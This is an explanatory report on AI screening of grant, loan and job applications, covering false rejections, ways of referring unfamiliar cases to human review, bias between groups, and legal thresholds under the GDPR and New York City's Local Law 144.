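### Tests for bias and the risk from retraining

Before the trial, the foundation checked its past selection decisions for bias, including by gender and geography, and found no evidence that its reviewers were systematically biased. This was a sensible first step because the models would learn from those decisions. However, models can treat groups differently even when past decisions look fair overall. For instance, they might give lower scores to phrasing that is common among people writing in a second language.

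Leaving out names doesn't rule out bias in the flags, because an applicant's writing may reveal something about her background. To check for bias, the foundation would have to compare flags across groups. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest asking whether women lead a larger share of flagged proposals than of all proposals, but they do not report the answer. Repeating the comparison for the readers' decisions would also help, since readers could correct a bias in the flags or add their own.

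Retraining could make the system's mistakes harder to find. The foundation plans to retrain the models every year with data from the latest round. Rejected proposals have no review scores, but the paper proposes treating them as examples of the bottom class, with human experts checking the data. If the software flagged a good proposal because its method was unfamiliar, and both readers agreed to reject it, the next year's models would be trained on it as an example of a weak proposal, although no reviewer had scored it. The models would then be more likely to flag similar proposals, and each new rejection would make the earlier ones look correct.

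The foundation could avoid this by training only on proposals that reviewers had scored. But as the software removed more weak proposals, the models would have fewer examples of them. If reviewers fully reviewed a few rejected proposals each year, the foundation would have real scores for both training and checking the models.

### What "la Caixa" told applicants

The "la Caixa" Foundation disclosed its use of AI in the *Rules for Participation* for its 2025 call. Under these rules, an AI model uses text fields without personal data to flag proposals with a very low probability of selection. Two experts then decide whether each flagged proposal goes forward, and the rules state that "no Proposal will be discarded without expert human intervention". They also link to the foundation's paper.

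This stage's name in the rules, "content eligibility", is misleading. The models flag applicants for low predicted scores, not for breaking a stated rule that an applicant could check.

The foundation notifies rejected applicants by email and doesn't let them appeal, though they may apply again in later years. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had called the lack of an appeal their major concern, because the readers assess proposals only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the software. They wrote that the foundation must create a way to contest these rejections, but the 2025 rules still didn't allow appeals.

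### CRANE's promise and the proposals it left out

In June 2026 CRANE, a network with funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (part of UKRI), invited proposals for cybersecurity projects lasting up to nine months. It had about £580,000 to award, with a maximum of £50,000 per project. The call document, CRANE (2026), says that the network "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It also says that reviewers will be accountable for their reviews and that "final ranking decisions will be made by the members of the award panel".

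In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any person saw them.

The promise about reviewers and the panel could be true without protecting those applicants. A reviewer is accountable for a review she writes, but nobody reviewed the rejected proposals. The panel can make every final ranking decision about the proposals it receives without seeing the half that were rejected. The warning about AI disclosed that software might assess a proposal, but not that it could reject one on its own.

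An applicant could reasonably have concluded from other parts of the document that a person would at least look at her proposal before CRANE turned it down. The document made the panel responsible for identifying applications that were not fundable, and it described the panel as considering applications after review. One of the call's research topics was how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control.

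Before Estonia's research council had started its planned test, the Estonian vice-rector Mari Moora pointed out in ERR's *Prorektor* that experts answer personally for their assessments, declare that they have no conflicts of interest and risk their reputations if they behave badly. It is hard to say who does any of this when software rejects an application. Kristiina Tõnnisson, who heads the council, replied that it was still exploring a test and had made no decisions.

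CRANE's use of AI dismayed academics, who also criticised UKRI. On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that the network had committed to reviewing all applications again. CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page lists the call as closed and gives neither results nor an explanation of the AI triage.

Human review of the rejections would probably have taken little time. CRANE limited its largest proposals to 4,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read. If it had received 100 proposals and the AI had rejected 50, two people could each have read all 50 in a combined 33 hours or so. Writing full reviews would take much longer, but readers who only have to decide whether there is reasonable doubt about a rejection don't need to write them.

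### What a screening test in India found

The backlash against CRANE was about how it rejected proposals and doesn't show whether the AI chose badly. The best evidence on how many good proposals such screening can lose comes from India. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) tested two automated methods on 959 proposals to a national funding programme. A screening committee had sent 323 of these to expert review and rejected the other 636.

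The first method searched for keywords the researchers had chosen to match the programme's priorities, which favoured policy research over technology research. The second used an LLM to judge whether a proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes. Both methods used only the proposal's statement of objectives.

| | Keywords | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices that the method kept | 255 | 148 |
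| Committee's choices that it rejected | 68 | 175 |
| Committee's rejections that it kept | 115 | 96 |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 72% |

The LLM rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted experts to read. Its accuracy of 72 per cent is misleading, since a program that rejected everything would have been 66 per cent accurate. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that funders should judge screening by recall, the share of suitable proposals kept, because reviewers can correct a wrong acceptance later but never see a wrong rejection. Recall was 79 per cent for the keywords and 46 per cent for the LLM.

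The LLM was stricter, keeping 244 proposals compared with 370 for the keywords, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. To match the keywords, the LLM would have had to keep another 126 proposals, and 107 of those would have had to be the committee's choices.

The comparison is still limited evidence about LLMs in general. The researchers do not name the model, and they tested only one set of instructions. They also added fixed rules that excluded proposals containing certain out-of-scope phrases, and do not separate the errors those rules caused from the model's own. The keywords had an advantage too, because people who knew the programme chose them, and the researchers describe no separate set of proposals for testing them. The task was mainly to judge whether proposals fitted the call, rather than to predict their quality.

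The committee's decisions are also an imperfect standard, because a proposal sent to expert review doesn't necessarily deserve funding. Some of the 175 would have failed later, but all would have lost the chance to be assessed.

The results also show that human review of rejections stops saving work when the software rejects too many proposals. The LLM rejected 715 of the 959 proposals, so having two people read each rejected proposal would take 1,430 readings, far more than the 959 needed for one person to read everything. The check is practical at "la Caixa" because its software flags only about a sixth of applications.

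### UKRI's plan to test AI on past applications

UKRI wants to at least halve the time it takes to process applications by 2031. Several of the eight measures it is introducing from October 2026 don't involve AI. It will work with universities to limit the number of applications to popular calls, will interview applicants for some higher-risk awards, and will make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals.

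The other two relevant measures, desk rejection by staff and the retrospective trial of AI, are easy to confuse. A person decides each desk rejection, but may not be an expert in the applicant's field. UKRI will run the AI trial with the UK Metascience Unit on applications whose funding decisions are already final, so the trial can't affect who gets a grant.

A retrospective trial is well suited to studying false rejections. UKRI can count how many funded applications the AI would have removed if it had rejected the lowest 10, 20 or 50 per cent. It can also check whether those losses fall more heavily on some types of applicants. As in India, overall agreement would be a poor measure of success.

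Two problems could make the AI look better than it is. UKRI publishes abstracts of the projects it funds, so an LLM's training data may include descriptions of past winners but not of losers. Past applications may also contain less AI-written text than future ones, which could make the past ones easier to tell apart from each other. "la Caixa" avoided both problems in 2022 by running its software alongside a live round, before anyone knew who would win.

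Comparing the AI's output with past decisions also can't show how people would respond to it. If UKRI later asks staff to check the AI's rejections, it will need to test separately whether they catch the AI's errors.

### Who reads the rejected proposals

| Design | Who reads what the software rejects | Do they know its verdict? | What the funder can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| "la Caixa", 2022 trial | Two experts, and separately the usual reviewers | The experts knew that most had flags | Flags, experts' decisions and final results |
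| "la Caixa", from 2023 | Two experts | Yes | Flags and experts' decisions, with final results only for reinstated proposals |
| CRANE, original 2026 review | Nobody, according to Times Higher Education | – | No human assessments of the rejected half |
| Indian screening test | The screening committee | No | Both methods' verdicts and the committee's decisions |
| UKRI's retrospective trial | The people who assessed the applications at the time | No | The AI's conclusions and past decisions |

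Tests in which the software's verdict had no effect give the best evidence about how well it works. Once its rejections take effect, the selective labels problem returns, and the "la Caixa" readers only partly solve it because they read quickly and know the verdict.

The foundation could learn more from the human checks by mixing the flagged proposals with an equal number of unflagged ones, without telling readers which were which. In 2025 this would have raised the number of readings from 244 to 488. If readers wanted to remove almost as many unflagged proposals as flagged ones, their agreement with the software would be little evidence that it had flagged the right proposals. The foundation would have to send all the unflagged proposals to peer review whatever the readers thought, so that no applicant would be worse off.

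Keeping good records takes much less work. For each application, a funder needs to record the software's output and version, each reader's decision and reason, and the final result. "la Caixa" aims to log every flag, including those that its readers overturn. CRANE promises in its call document to keep a record of the decision-making process until March 2030, but doesn't specify what the record will contain.

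CRANE's reassessment could provide some of the missing evidence. Because it covers all the applications, the network can mix them together and not tell reviewers which ones the AI rejected. It could then publish the number of proposals in the rejected half that reviewers rated highly enough to fund. If the network had the rejected proposals reassessed separately, or told reviewers what the AI had decided, it would be much harder to tell whether the reviewers had reached their own conclusions.

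## Sending unfamiliar applications to human review

The screening test in India showed that having people check every machine rejection stops saving work when the software rejects most applications. A funder in that position needs a rule for referring the rejections most likely to be wrong. Low-precedent cases, which resemble few of the past applications the score is based on, are obvious candidates. But they can be hard to find, because the software may give them very low scores with high confidence.

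### Why a score is weakest where precedents are few

If a model has data on 100 past proposals similar to a new one, 10 of which won funding, it can estimate the new proposal's chance at 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With only four similar proposals, the standard error would be about 15 points, and the estimate would mean very little. With none, the model has to extrapolate from proposals of other kinds.

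Extrapolation can make a model more confident. Imagine a simple model trained on applicants who had each published between 5 and 20 papers. It estimates an applicant's chance of funding, $p$, from her number of papers, $n$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-4+0.4n$$

Someone with ten papers has a 50 per cent chance, someone with five has 12 per cent, and an industrial scientist with 20 patents and no papers has less than 2 per cent. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own prediction, so this model is 88 per cent confident in rejecting the applicant with five papers and more than 98 per cent confident in rejecting the industrial scientist. Its data included nobody like her, so the figure for her comes from extending a curve into a region where the funder has no evidence about its shape.

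### Three reasons to doubt a score

A score can be doubtful because it is borderline, because models disagree about it, or because the application is unlike the past data. The table gives an invented proposal for each case, with three models' estimates of its chance of funding.

| Reason for doubt | The models' estimates | Similar past proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline score | 48%, 50%, 51% | 200, of which half won |
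| Disagreement | 5%, 30%, 80% | 15, with mixed results |
| Unlike the past data | 1%, 2%, 2% | None |

More data of the same kind would hardly change the borderline estimate, since similar proposals win about half the time. A reviewer can improve on it only by noticing something the model doesn't use. Where the models' estimates differ, several patterns fit the past data, and more examples would help show which is right. A rule based only on the estimates would never refer the proposal with no precedents, because the models all give it almost no chance, which makes it look like the safest rejection of the three.

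### Chow's rule

The oldest referral rule compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of a review. It takes its name from C. K. Chow, who published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. Let $p$ be the probability that an application deserves to go forward, $c_R$ the cost of wrongly rejecting it, $c_A$ the cost of wrongly accepting it, and $c_H$ the cost of human review. Rejecting it has an expected cost of $p\,c_R$, and accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_A$. The organisation would choose the cheaper of the two, so it should refer the application if

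$$\min\{p\,c_R,\ (1-p)\,c_A\}>c_H.$$

Suppose a review by three people counts as a loss of 3 units, a false rejection as 60 and a false acceptance as 10. The software should reject applications with a $p$ below 5 per cent, accept those above 70 per cent, and refer the rest. The imaginary funder never lets software accept a proposal, so it needs only the lower threshold.

This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they recognise only a share $q$ of the deserving applications, referral saves $p\,q\,c_R$, and the lower threshold rises to $c_H/(q\,c_R)$. If $q$ is one half, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent.

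Chow's rule also depends on $p$ being accurate. The model above would give the industrial scientist a $p$ of less than 2 per cent, so the rule would reject her without a review. If her true chance were above 5 per cent, the error would be in the model's estimate, because the rule would have referred her given an accurate $p$.

### Distance to the nearest past cases

A funder can instead measure precedent directly. Software turns each application into a list of numbers, $x$, representing its topic, methods and other features. It then finds the $k$ past applications closest to the new one and averages their distances:

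$$d_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-x_{(i)}\rVert$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th closest past application. An application whose three closest lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has an average of 0.3, while one whose three closest lie at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 has an average of 1.0. The funder can set a threshold by calculating the same average for each past application and sending a new one to human review if its average is higher than, say, 95 per cent of theirs.

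Only past cases with a known result should count as precedents, so a lender should leave out the applicants it refused.

The choice of features matters even more. A proposal may be far from the others because its author writes unusually, or close to them despite a radical idea because it concerns a common disease. Proposals written with language models may also look less novel than they are, if the models make them more like last year's awards, as Qian and colleagues' findings suggest. Distance from a funder's archive doesn't measure how unfamiliar a proposal is to an LLM trained on other text.

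### Filling 80 review places

Suppose the imaginary funder's system rejects 600 applications, ten of which deserve an award. The funder can spare 240 human reviews, enough to give 80 of the rejected applications three reviews each.

Suppose also that 80 of the 600 are low-precedent cases and contain five of the deserving proposals. The model gives each of them about a 0.5 per cent chance. The 80 familiar proposals just below the cutoff contain three more, and the other 440 contain two.

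| How the funder fills the 80 places | Deserving proposals it reviews |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.3 on average |
| Highest estimated chance | 3 |
| Furthest from past cases | 5 |
| Half by each of the last two rules | About 4 |

The distance rule uses 48 reviews for each deserving proposal, which is within the funder's limit of 60. Picking the proposals with the highest estimates uses 80. If the funder knew the true chances, Chow's rule would also choose the low-precedent cases, because their chance of being deserving is 5 in 80 (6.25 per cent), above the rule's threshold of 5 per cent, while the chance for the cases with the highest estimates is 3 in 80 (3.75 per cent).

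If there were three deserving proposals among the unfamiliar cases and five near the cutoff, the order would reverse. A funder can't know in advance which is true, so it makes sense to divide the places between the two groups at first and adjust the split once reviewers have read some of each.

### Disagreement, conformal prediction and learning to defer

An organisation can easily measure disagreement by training several models on different samples of its data and calculating the standard deviation of their estimates. "la Caixa" uses a simple version in which its software flags a proposal only when all three models agree. But the models can all make the same error, and in the industrial scientist's case they might all extend the same curve.

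Conformal prediction turns a model's estimates into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate. The funder sets aside 99 past applications with known results that it didn't use to train the model. For each, it records one minus the probability the model gave to the true result. If the model gave "funded" 70 per cent and the proposal was funded, the figure is 0.3. The funder takes the 90th smallest of the 99 figures as its limit.

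Suppose the limit is 0.8, so that for a new application the software keeps every answer with a probability of at least 20 per cent. If a proposal has a 35 per cent chance of funding, the software keeps both "funded" and "rejected" and sends the proposal to a person. If the chance is 3 per cent, it keeps only "rejected".

The set will contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time, provided that new applications come from the same mix as the 99. This is an average over all applications, so if 100 of 1,000 are low-precedent cases, the software could be wrong about every one of them and still meet the guarantee. It could also miss all 50 deserving proposals. Setting a separate limit based on past winners helps the software miss fewer deserving proposals, but there are still no past cases from which to set one for a new kind of proposal.

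Other developers train a model to defer, which means passing on the applications that people are more likely to get right. In a simple version, the model refers an application if

$$P(\text{person right}\mid x)-P(\text{software right}\mid x)>c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a review on the same scale. A borderline application may then stay with the software, because people would do no better. To train such a model, the organisation needs past cases with both a human decision and a reliable answer. Lenders have repayment records for some of their cases. Funders often have only the reviewers' own judgement, which would make the reviewers right by definition.

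### How MIT Solve divides its applications

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions that offer up to $1 million in funding for projects that tackle social problems. In 2025 it received more than 2,900 applications, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand, or about four minutes each. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that an AI tool halved the screening time. If staff spent no time on the applications the tool decided and the usual four minutes on each of the others, they reviewed about half of all applications.

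The tool estimates each application's probability of passing the first round, then marks it "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide the applications marked "To Review". Like Chow's rule, the tool uses two thresholds with a band between them, and it has the same weakness. An unusual application that gets a very low probability is marked "Fail", so no one has to read it.

MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff rejected most of the applications referred to them, from 59 per cent in the economic prosperity competition to 73 per cent in health. About 3 per cent of those referred reached the semifinals, and under 1 per cent became finalists or winners. MIT Solve is therefore considering stricter thresholds, which would let the software reject more of the weakest applications without a human decision.

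Moving the threshold could save time with little loss, because the referred applications that staff passed had higher estimated probabilities on average than those they failed. But if about 1,450 applications went to staff, the 3 per cent that became semifinalists would number roughly 43. Before making the change, MIT Solve could check how many of those semifinalists it would have lost, and whether they were the more unusual ones.

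Staff also audited 80 applications that the software had passed or failed by itself, and agreed with its decisions on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the software had passed an application that staff would have failed, which later rounds can correct. In the other two, it had failed an application that staff would have passed. On a second look, staff decided the software had been right about one of these. The other was a mistake, though reviewers thought the application wouldn't have reached the semifinals.

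This is reassuring about the typical rejection, but the sample is small. If 40 of the 80 were machine rejections and none deserved a semifinal place, the true share of machine rejections that deserved one could still be as high as 7 per cent. A random sample would also contain few unfamiliar applications. MIT Solve could learn more about these by auditing the "Fail" applications least like its past cases.

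The software was worse at explaining its decisions. Staff found at least one of its reasons wrong in 53 per cent of the applications that both they and the software had failed, often about how well an idea fitted the competition or used technology. A reviewer who checks only whether a rejection has a plausible reason may therefore be judging it by the least reliable part of the output.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on how such reasons affect people. In it, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 health competition. The researchers randomly varied whether screeners worked alone, saw pass or fail recommendations from GPT-4, or saw recommendations with a written rationale. Screeners who saw either kind of recommendation were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those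 working alone. On subjective criteria, they followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without. Lane and colleagues describe these rationales as plausible narratives that don't explain how the model reached its answer.

MIT Solve found that AI help brought reviewers' decisions, especially novices', closer to those of experts, but warns that the AI's persuasive rationales could lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas. Experience may offer reviewers limited protection against this. Wagh and Hanna, in *The Future of Grant-Making*, write that seasoned reviewers used the AI more selectively, whereas Lane and colleagues found similar effects for experts and non-experts. Hiding the recommendation matters most for an application with few precedents, because the organisation sent it to human review on the grounds that the recommendation may be worthless.

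Wagh and Hanna suggest another way to divide the work, in which software assesses objective criteria such as location and people judge potential impact and innovation. This would prevent software from misjudging the quality of an unfamiliar proposal, but people would still have to judge the quality of every eligible application.

### Loan applicants without a credit history

Lenders can often recognise a low-precedent case without measuring its distance from past cases. A credit score summarises how someone has handled past debts, so a young adult or a recent immigrant who has never borrowed may have no score. A lender can refer every such applicant to an underwriter, an employee who assesses the risk by hand. The underwriter might look at payslips, bank statements, savings and a record of rent or utility payments.

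This differs from an override because there is no score to depart from. The underwriter also has new evidence, so she is more likely to improve on the software than a reviewer who rereads the same form.

The rule fails if the software conceals missing history. A developer might replace the missing history with zero or the average value, and the model would then produce an ordinary-looking score. Someone with a single phone contract may also get a score based on very little history. A lender can avoid both problems by recording how much history each score is based on and referring applicants below a minimum to human review.

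Even a good referral process may not give the lender better data. If the underwriter refuses the loan, the applicant still has no history when she next applies, and the lender has no new case to learn from. A small first loan would start to fix both problems while limiting the lender's risk.

### Confident errors in particular groups

A referral rule based on confidence can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models that decided only the cases in which their confidence was above a threshold, using five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. As the models left more of the uncertain cases undecided, their average accuracy on the rest rose in every dataset. But accuracy rose much less for the group where it was lowest to begin with, and sometimes fell.

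In one task, a model judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. When it decided every case, it was right 65 per cent of the time for the worst-performing group and 77 per cent for the next worst. When it decided only the half of cases in which it was most confident, accuracy rose to 75 and 95 per cent, but the worst group's error rate went from about one and a half times the other group's to five times.

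When a model identified hair colour in a dataset of celebrity photographs, its accuracy for the worst-performing group fell as the confidence threshold rose. In that group, the model's more confident predictions were more likely to be wrong.

The chest X-rays show how this can happen. The model had to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to detect the tube instead, and may then classify an untreated patient as healthy with high confidence. Similarly, a hiring model that has learned to favor well-known employers could confidently reject a good applicant from an unknown firm. A referral rule based on confidence would then not send her application to a recruiter.

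Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were already known to learn such shortcuts, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. They also measured only the cases the model kept. The final gap could be smaller if people decided the remaining cases well and more of those cases came from the group on which the model did worst.

Changing the model helped more than changing the threshold. Models trained from the start to perform about equally well for every group became more accurate for all groups when they abstained on uncertain cases. This training requires group labels and enough examples of each group to learn from. The method could help a funder that has 200 past proposals from small universities judge new ones, but it could not help with a kind of research the funder has never seen.

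A funder can test how its software handles new kinds of research by removing one field's past proposals, such as those in marine biology, from the training data and training the model on the rest. The funder then has the model score the marine biology proposals and counts how many past winners the model would have rejected, and how many of those the referral rule would have sent to a person. Repeating this for 20 fields would give a much better idea of the risk than the model's average accuracy does. The test is still imperfect, because a known field left out of the data probably differs less from the training data than a new field would.

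### Reviewers also mark down novel proposals

Referral helps only if the people who receive unfamiliar applications judge them better than the software does. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) gives reason to doubt that they do. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to proposals in a grant competition at a research university, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores.

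Because reviewers were assigned at random, harsher reviewers don't explain the novel proposals' lower scores. Random assignment doesn't show whether the proposals deserved those scores, since some novel ideas are bad. The "la Caixa" trial also suggests that unfamiliar projects are rated lower, but on much weaker evidence. The two eventual winners that its readers would have rejected were both unlike typical winning projects.

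This changes the example of the 80 review places, which assumed the reviewers were right by counting a proposal as deserving if people would have picked it. Suppose the funder cares about later results instead, and the numbers of deserving proposals stay the same. If reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the good familiar proposals but only 40 per cent of the good unfamiliar ones, reading the 80 proposals near the cutoff rescues an average of 2.4 out of 3 good ones, while the distance rule, which sends reviewers the 80 unfamiliar proposals, rescues an average of 2 out of 5.

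A model trained to choose which applications go to human reviewers could make this worse. If it learned that reviewers often misjudge novel proposals, it would stop sending them those proposals, even though its own assessments might be no more accurate.

Reviewers may also reject unfamiliar work for a defensible reason. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a study of AI news systems in a language with few speakers to one on a popular English-language system. The English project already has data, accepted measures and early results, so a panel can reasonably call it more feasible. If panels keep deciding on that basis, the smaller language will remain poorly studied because it lacks earlier research. Trattner and LaRosa expect panels to rely more on these track records as AI makes polished prose less informative.

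A Dutch study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared early-career researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Although their review scores were almost identical, the winners received more than twice as much further funding over the next eight years. Part of the gap arose because those who missed out were less likely to apply again. An early false rejection can therefore leave a funder with fewer precedents for years.

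### Selecting unfamiliar candidates to learn about them

An organisation can also select some unfamiliar applicants and see how they do. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied this approach with data from a Fortune 500 firm choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It compared the firm's recruiters with two models that estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed.

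The standard model picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The other added an uncertainty bonus, which in its simplest form gives each applicant a score of

$$U=\hat p+\alpha s,$$

where $\hat p$ is her estimated chance, $s$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. An applicant with a familiar background has an estimate of 30 per cent, give or take 2 points, and scores 0.32. An applicant with an unusual background has an estimate of 24 per cent, give or take 10, and scores 0.34, so she gets the interview.

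The bonus shrinks as the firm learns more about a background. If the firm interviews 50 people with similar backgrounds and hires five, the estimate for that background falls to about 10 per cent, give or take 4 percentage points, and the model stops favouring it. If the firm hires 20, the model keeps selecting such people because they now have a good record. The standard model also updates its estimates after each round, but it never selects anyone for what the firm would learn.

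| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share later hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a firm need not choose between diversity and quality. This is true relative to the recruiters, because the model with the bonus did better than they did on both. But it yielded about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. The firm would make up some of that loss later if what it learned improved its future choices.

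When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the model with the bonus still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. It also selected better candidates than a standard model with quotas for each group.

The figures in the last column are estimates because of the selective labels problem. Li and colleagues used three methods to get around it:

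- They looked only at real interviewees. Those with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with hiring.
- For applicants without an interview, they inferred the result from interviewees with similar résumés. This works if recruiters had no important information that is missing from the data, which is plausible because they too saw little more than the résumé.
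- They used the fact that the firm assigned applicants to screeners at random. Some people got an interview only because their screener was lenient, and among them, those with high scores from the bonus model did better.

The second method, which produced the figures in the table, is least reliable for the applicants the bonus favours. An applicant with a rare background resembles few past interviewees, so her estimate is based on only a handful of people. The models also ran on past data and could learn only from applicants the firm had interviewed. A live trial would show what happens when the firm interviews people no recruiter would have chosen.

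Hiring is also the firm's own decision, so the models may have learned its interviewers' prejudices. For a small number of employees, the researchers had performance ratings and promotions as well. Both models' scores were more closely related to these outcomes than the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters, but these employees were a highly selected group.

In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes over time in how likely different applicants were to be hired, and the exploring models learned about these changes more effectively. This matters for research funding because a field with a poor record can improve quickly after a new method arrives. A model that always picks past winners would give the funder no new evidence about that field.

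### Keeping the cost of learning low

This firm risks little by exploring because a disappointing interview takes perhaps an hour, whereas a disappointing grant could cost a funder hundreds of thousands of pounds. A funder can reduce its risk by using the bonus to choose proposals for full review and leaving the awards to its panel. In the example above, it would fill all 80 places with the proposals that have the highest $U$, which combines a proposal's estimated chance with its unfamiliarity. It would then learn what reviewers think of such proposals, but not how the projects would have turned out.

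*Exploration for Human Capital*, a study of the market for MBA graduates, found that uncertainty about how well candidates fitted an industry made firms less willing to hire them, particularly where dismissing and replacing staff was expensive. Firms valued probationary work because it let them learn more about candidates before offering a permanent job.

Trattner and LaRosa propose something similar for research. A limited preparation grant would pay for the work a good question needs before it can compete, such as building a dataset or finding a partner. The funder would judge the grant by the uncertainty it resolves. In their example, a year of preparation could show whether usable data on the smaller language exist. Even if they don't, the funder would have learned something it couldn't have learned from a score or another reading of the proposal.

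## Legal tests of score weight and human involvement

Employers sometimes limit how much a score counts, or have a manager review the software's results, mainly because of the law. Several laws on automated decisions apply only if the score counts for enough or if no person was properly involved, and these thresholds vary widely from law to law.

Suppose an employer's software scores each CV, and staff mark an interview and a work sample without seeing that score. The score counts for 40 per cent of the result and the two human marks for 30 per cent each. The employer later cuts the score's weight to 30 per cent and raises the weight of each human mark to 35 per cent. The standard deviation is 20 points for the software's scores and 5 points for each set of human marks. The three measures are uncorrelated, and the top tenth of applicants get jobs.

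### Decisions based "solely" on automation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), its Article 22 applies to a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

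The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because a bank could have an employee sign every refusal. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit bureau involved. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

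The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the Court relied on a finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's other main reason, that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in people's protection. The bureau could then say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that a person had decided.

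Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) points out that the ruling brings companies that supply scores within Article 22 and treats the article as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. The Court left it to a judge in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German law permitted SCHUFA's scoring.

If the employer in the example runs its own software, it has a good argument that neither version of its formula is solely automated, because staff mark the interviews and work samples. If it buys the scores from another company, the ruling may apply, but the Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". The cut to 30 per cent has little effect on results. If all the marks are normally distributed, an applicant with a below-average software score and no staff marks yet still has less than a 1 in 2,500 chance of a job.

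Courts would need to take some care when applying the "almost all cases" test to jobs or grants, because when 90 per cent of applicants fail, a low score will almost always precede a rejection even if the employer ignores it. A fairer test would compare the rejection rates of people with low and high scores.

### New York City's test of the largest criterion

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software used in hiring and promotion, and requires employers to obtain a bias audit and notify applicants. The New York City Administrative Code applies it to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's consumer protection department then defined that phrase much more narrowly. Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-300 Definitions*, a tool is covered only if the employer does one of the following:

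- relies solely on its output
- gives its output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses its output to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human decisions.

In the example, the law covers the score when its weight is 40 per cent, because the other criteria have 30 per cent each. If its weight is 30 per cent, the score is no longer the largest criterion and the second test doesn't apply. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) says that employers whose use falls outside the three tests appear to need no audit.

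The change need not affect anyone's chances. Here are four applicants for two jobs.

| Applicant | Software | Interview | Work sample | Result at 40/30/30 | Result at 30/35/35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 72 | 78.6 | 76.7 |
| Boris | 85 | 74 | 70 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| Carla | 60 | 75 | 73 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| David | 50 | 78 | 76 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Ana and Boris get the jobs under both formulas. If only the staff's marks counted, the order would be reversed, and David and Carla would get the jobs. In the full applicant pool, the software's effective weight falls only from about 93 to 85 per cent.

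The employer may not even have to change the formula. It could keep the score at 40 per cent and merge the interview and work sample into a single criterion called "staff assessment", worth 60 per cent. Every applicant would get the same result, but the score would no longer outweigh every other criterion. The definition doesn't specify when two assessments count as one criterion. It also, oddly, covers a score worth only 20 per cent if the employer has eight other criteria worth 10 per cent each.

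Carla could argue under the third test that the software overruled the staff. The employer would reply that the staff never reached a conclusion about whom to hire, because they only supplied marks for the formula. An earlier draft of the test would have given her a better case. The law firm Proskauer and CDT's *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) both quote that draft as covering output used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The city later dropped "or modify".

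CDT, a civil liberties group, objected that even that draft was narrower than the law the city council had passed. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, criticized a later draft on similar grounds. The objection seems right, since a score that reverses the staff's order of preference surely "substantially assists" the decision. The city could have avoided much of the problem by basing its test on how often the score changes who is hired, although employers would have found that harder than comparing percentages.

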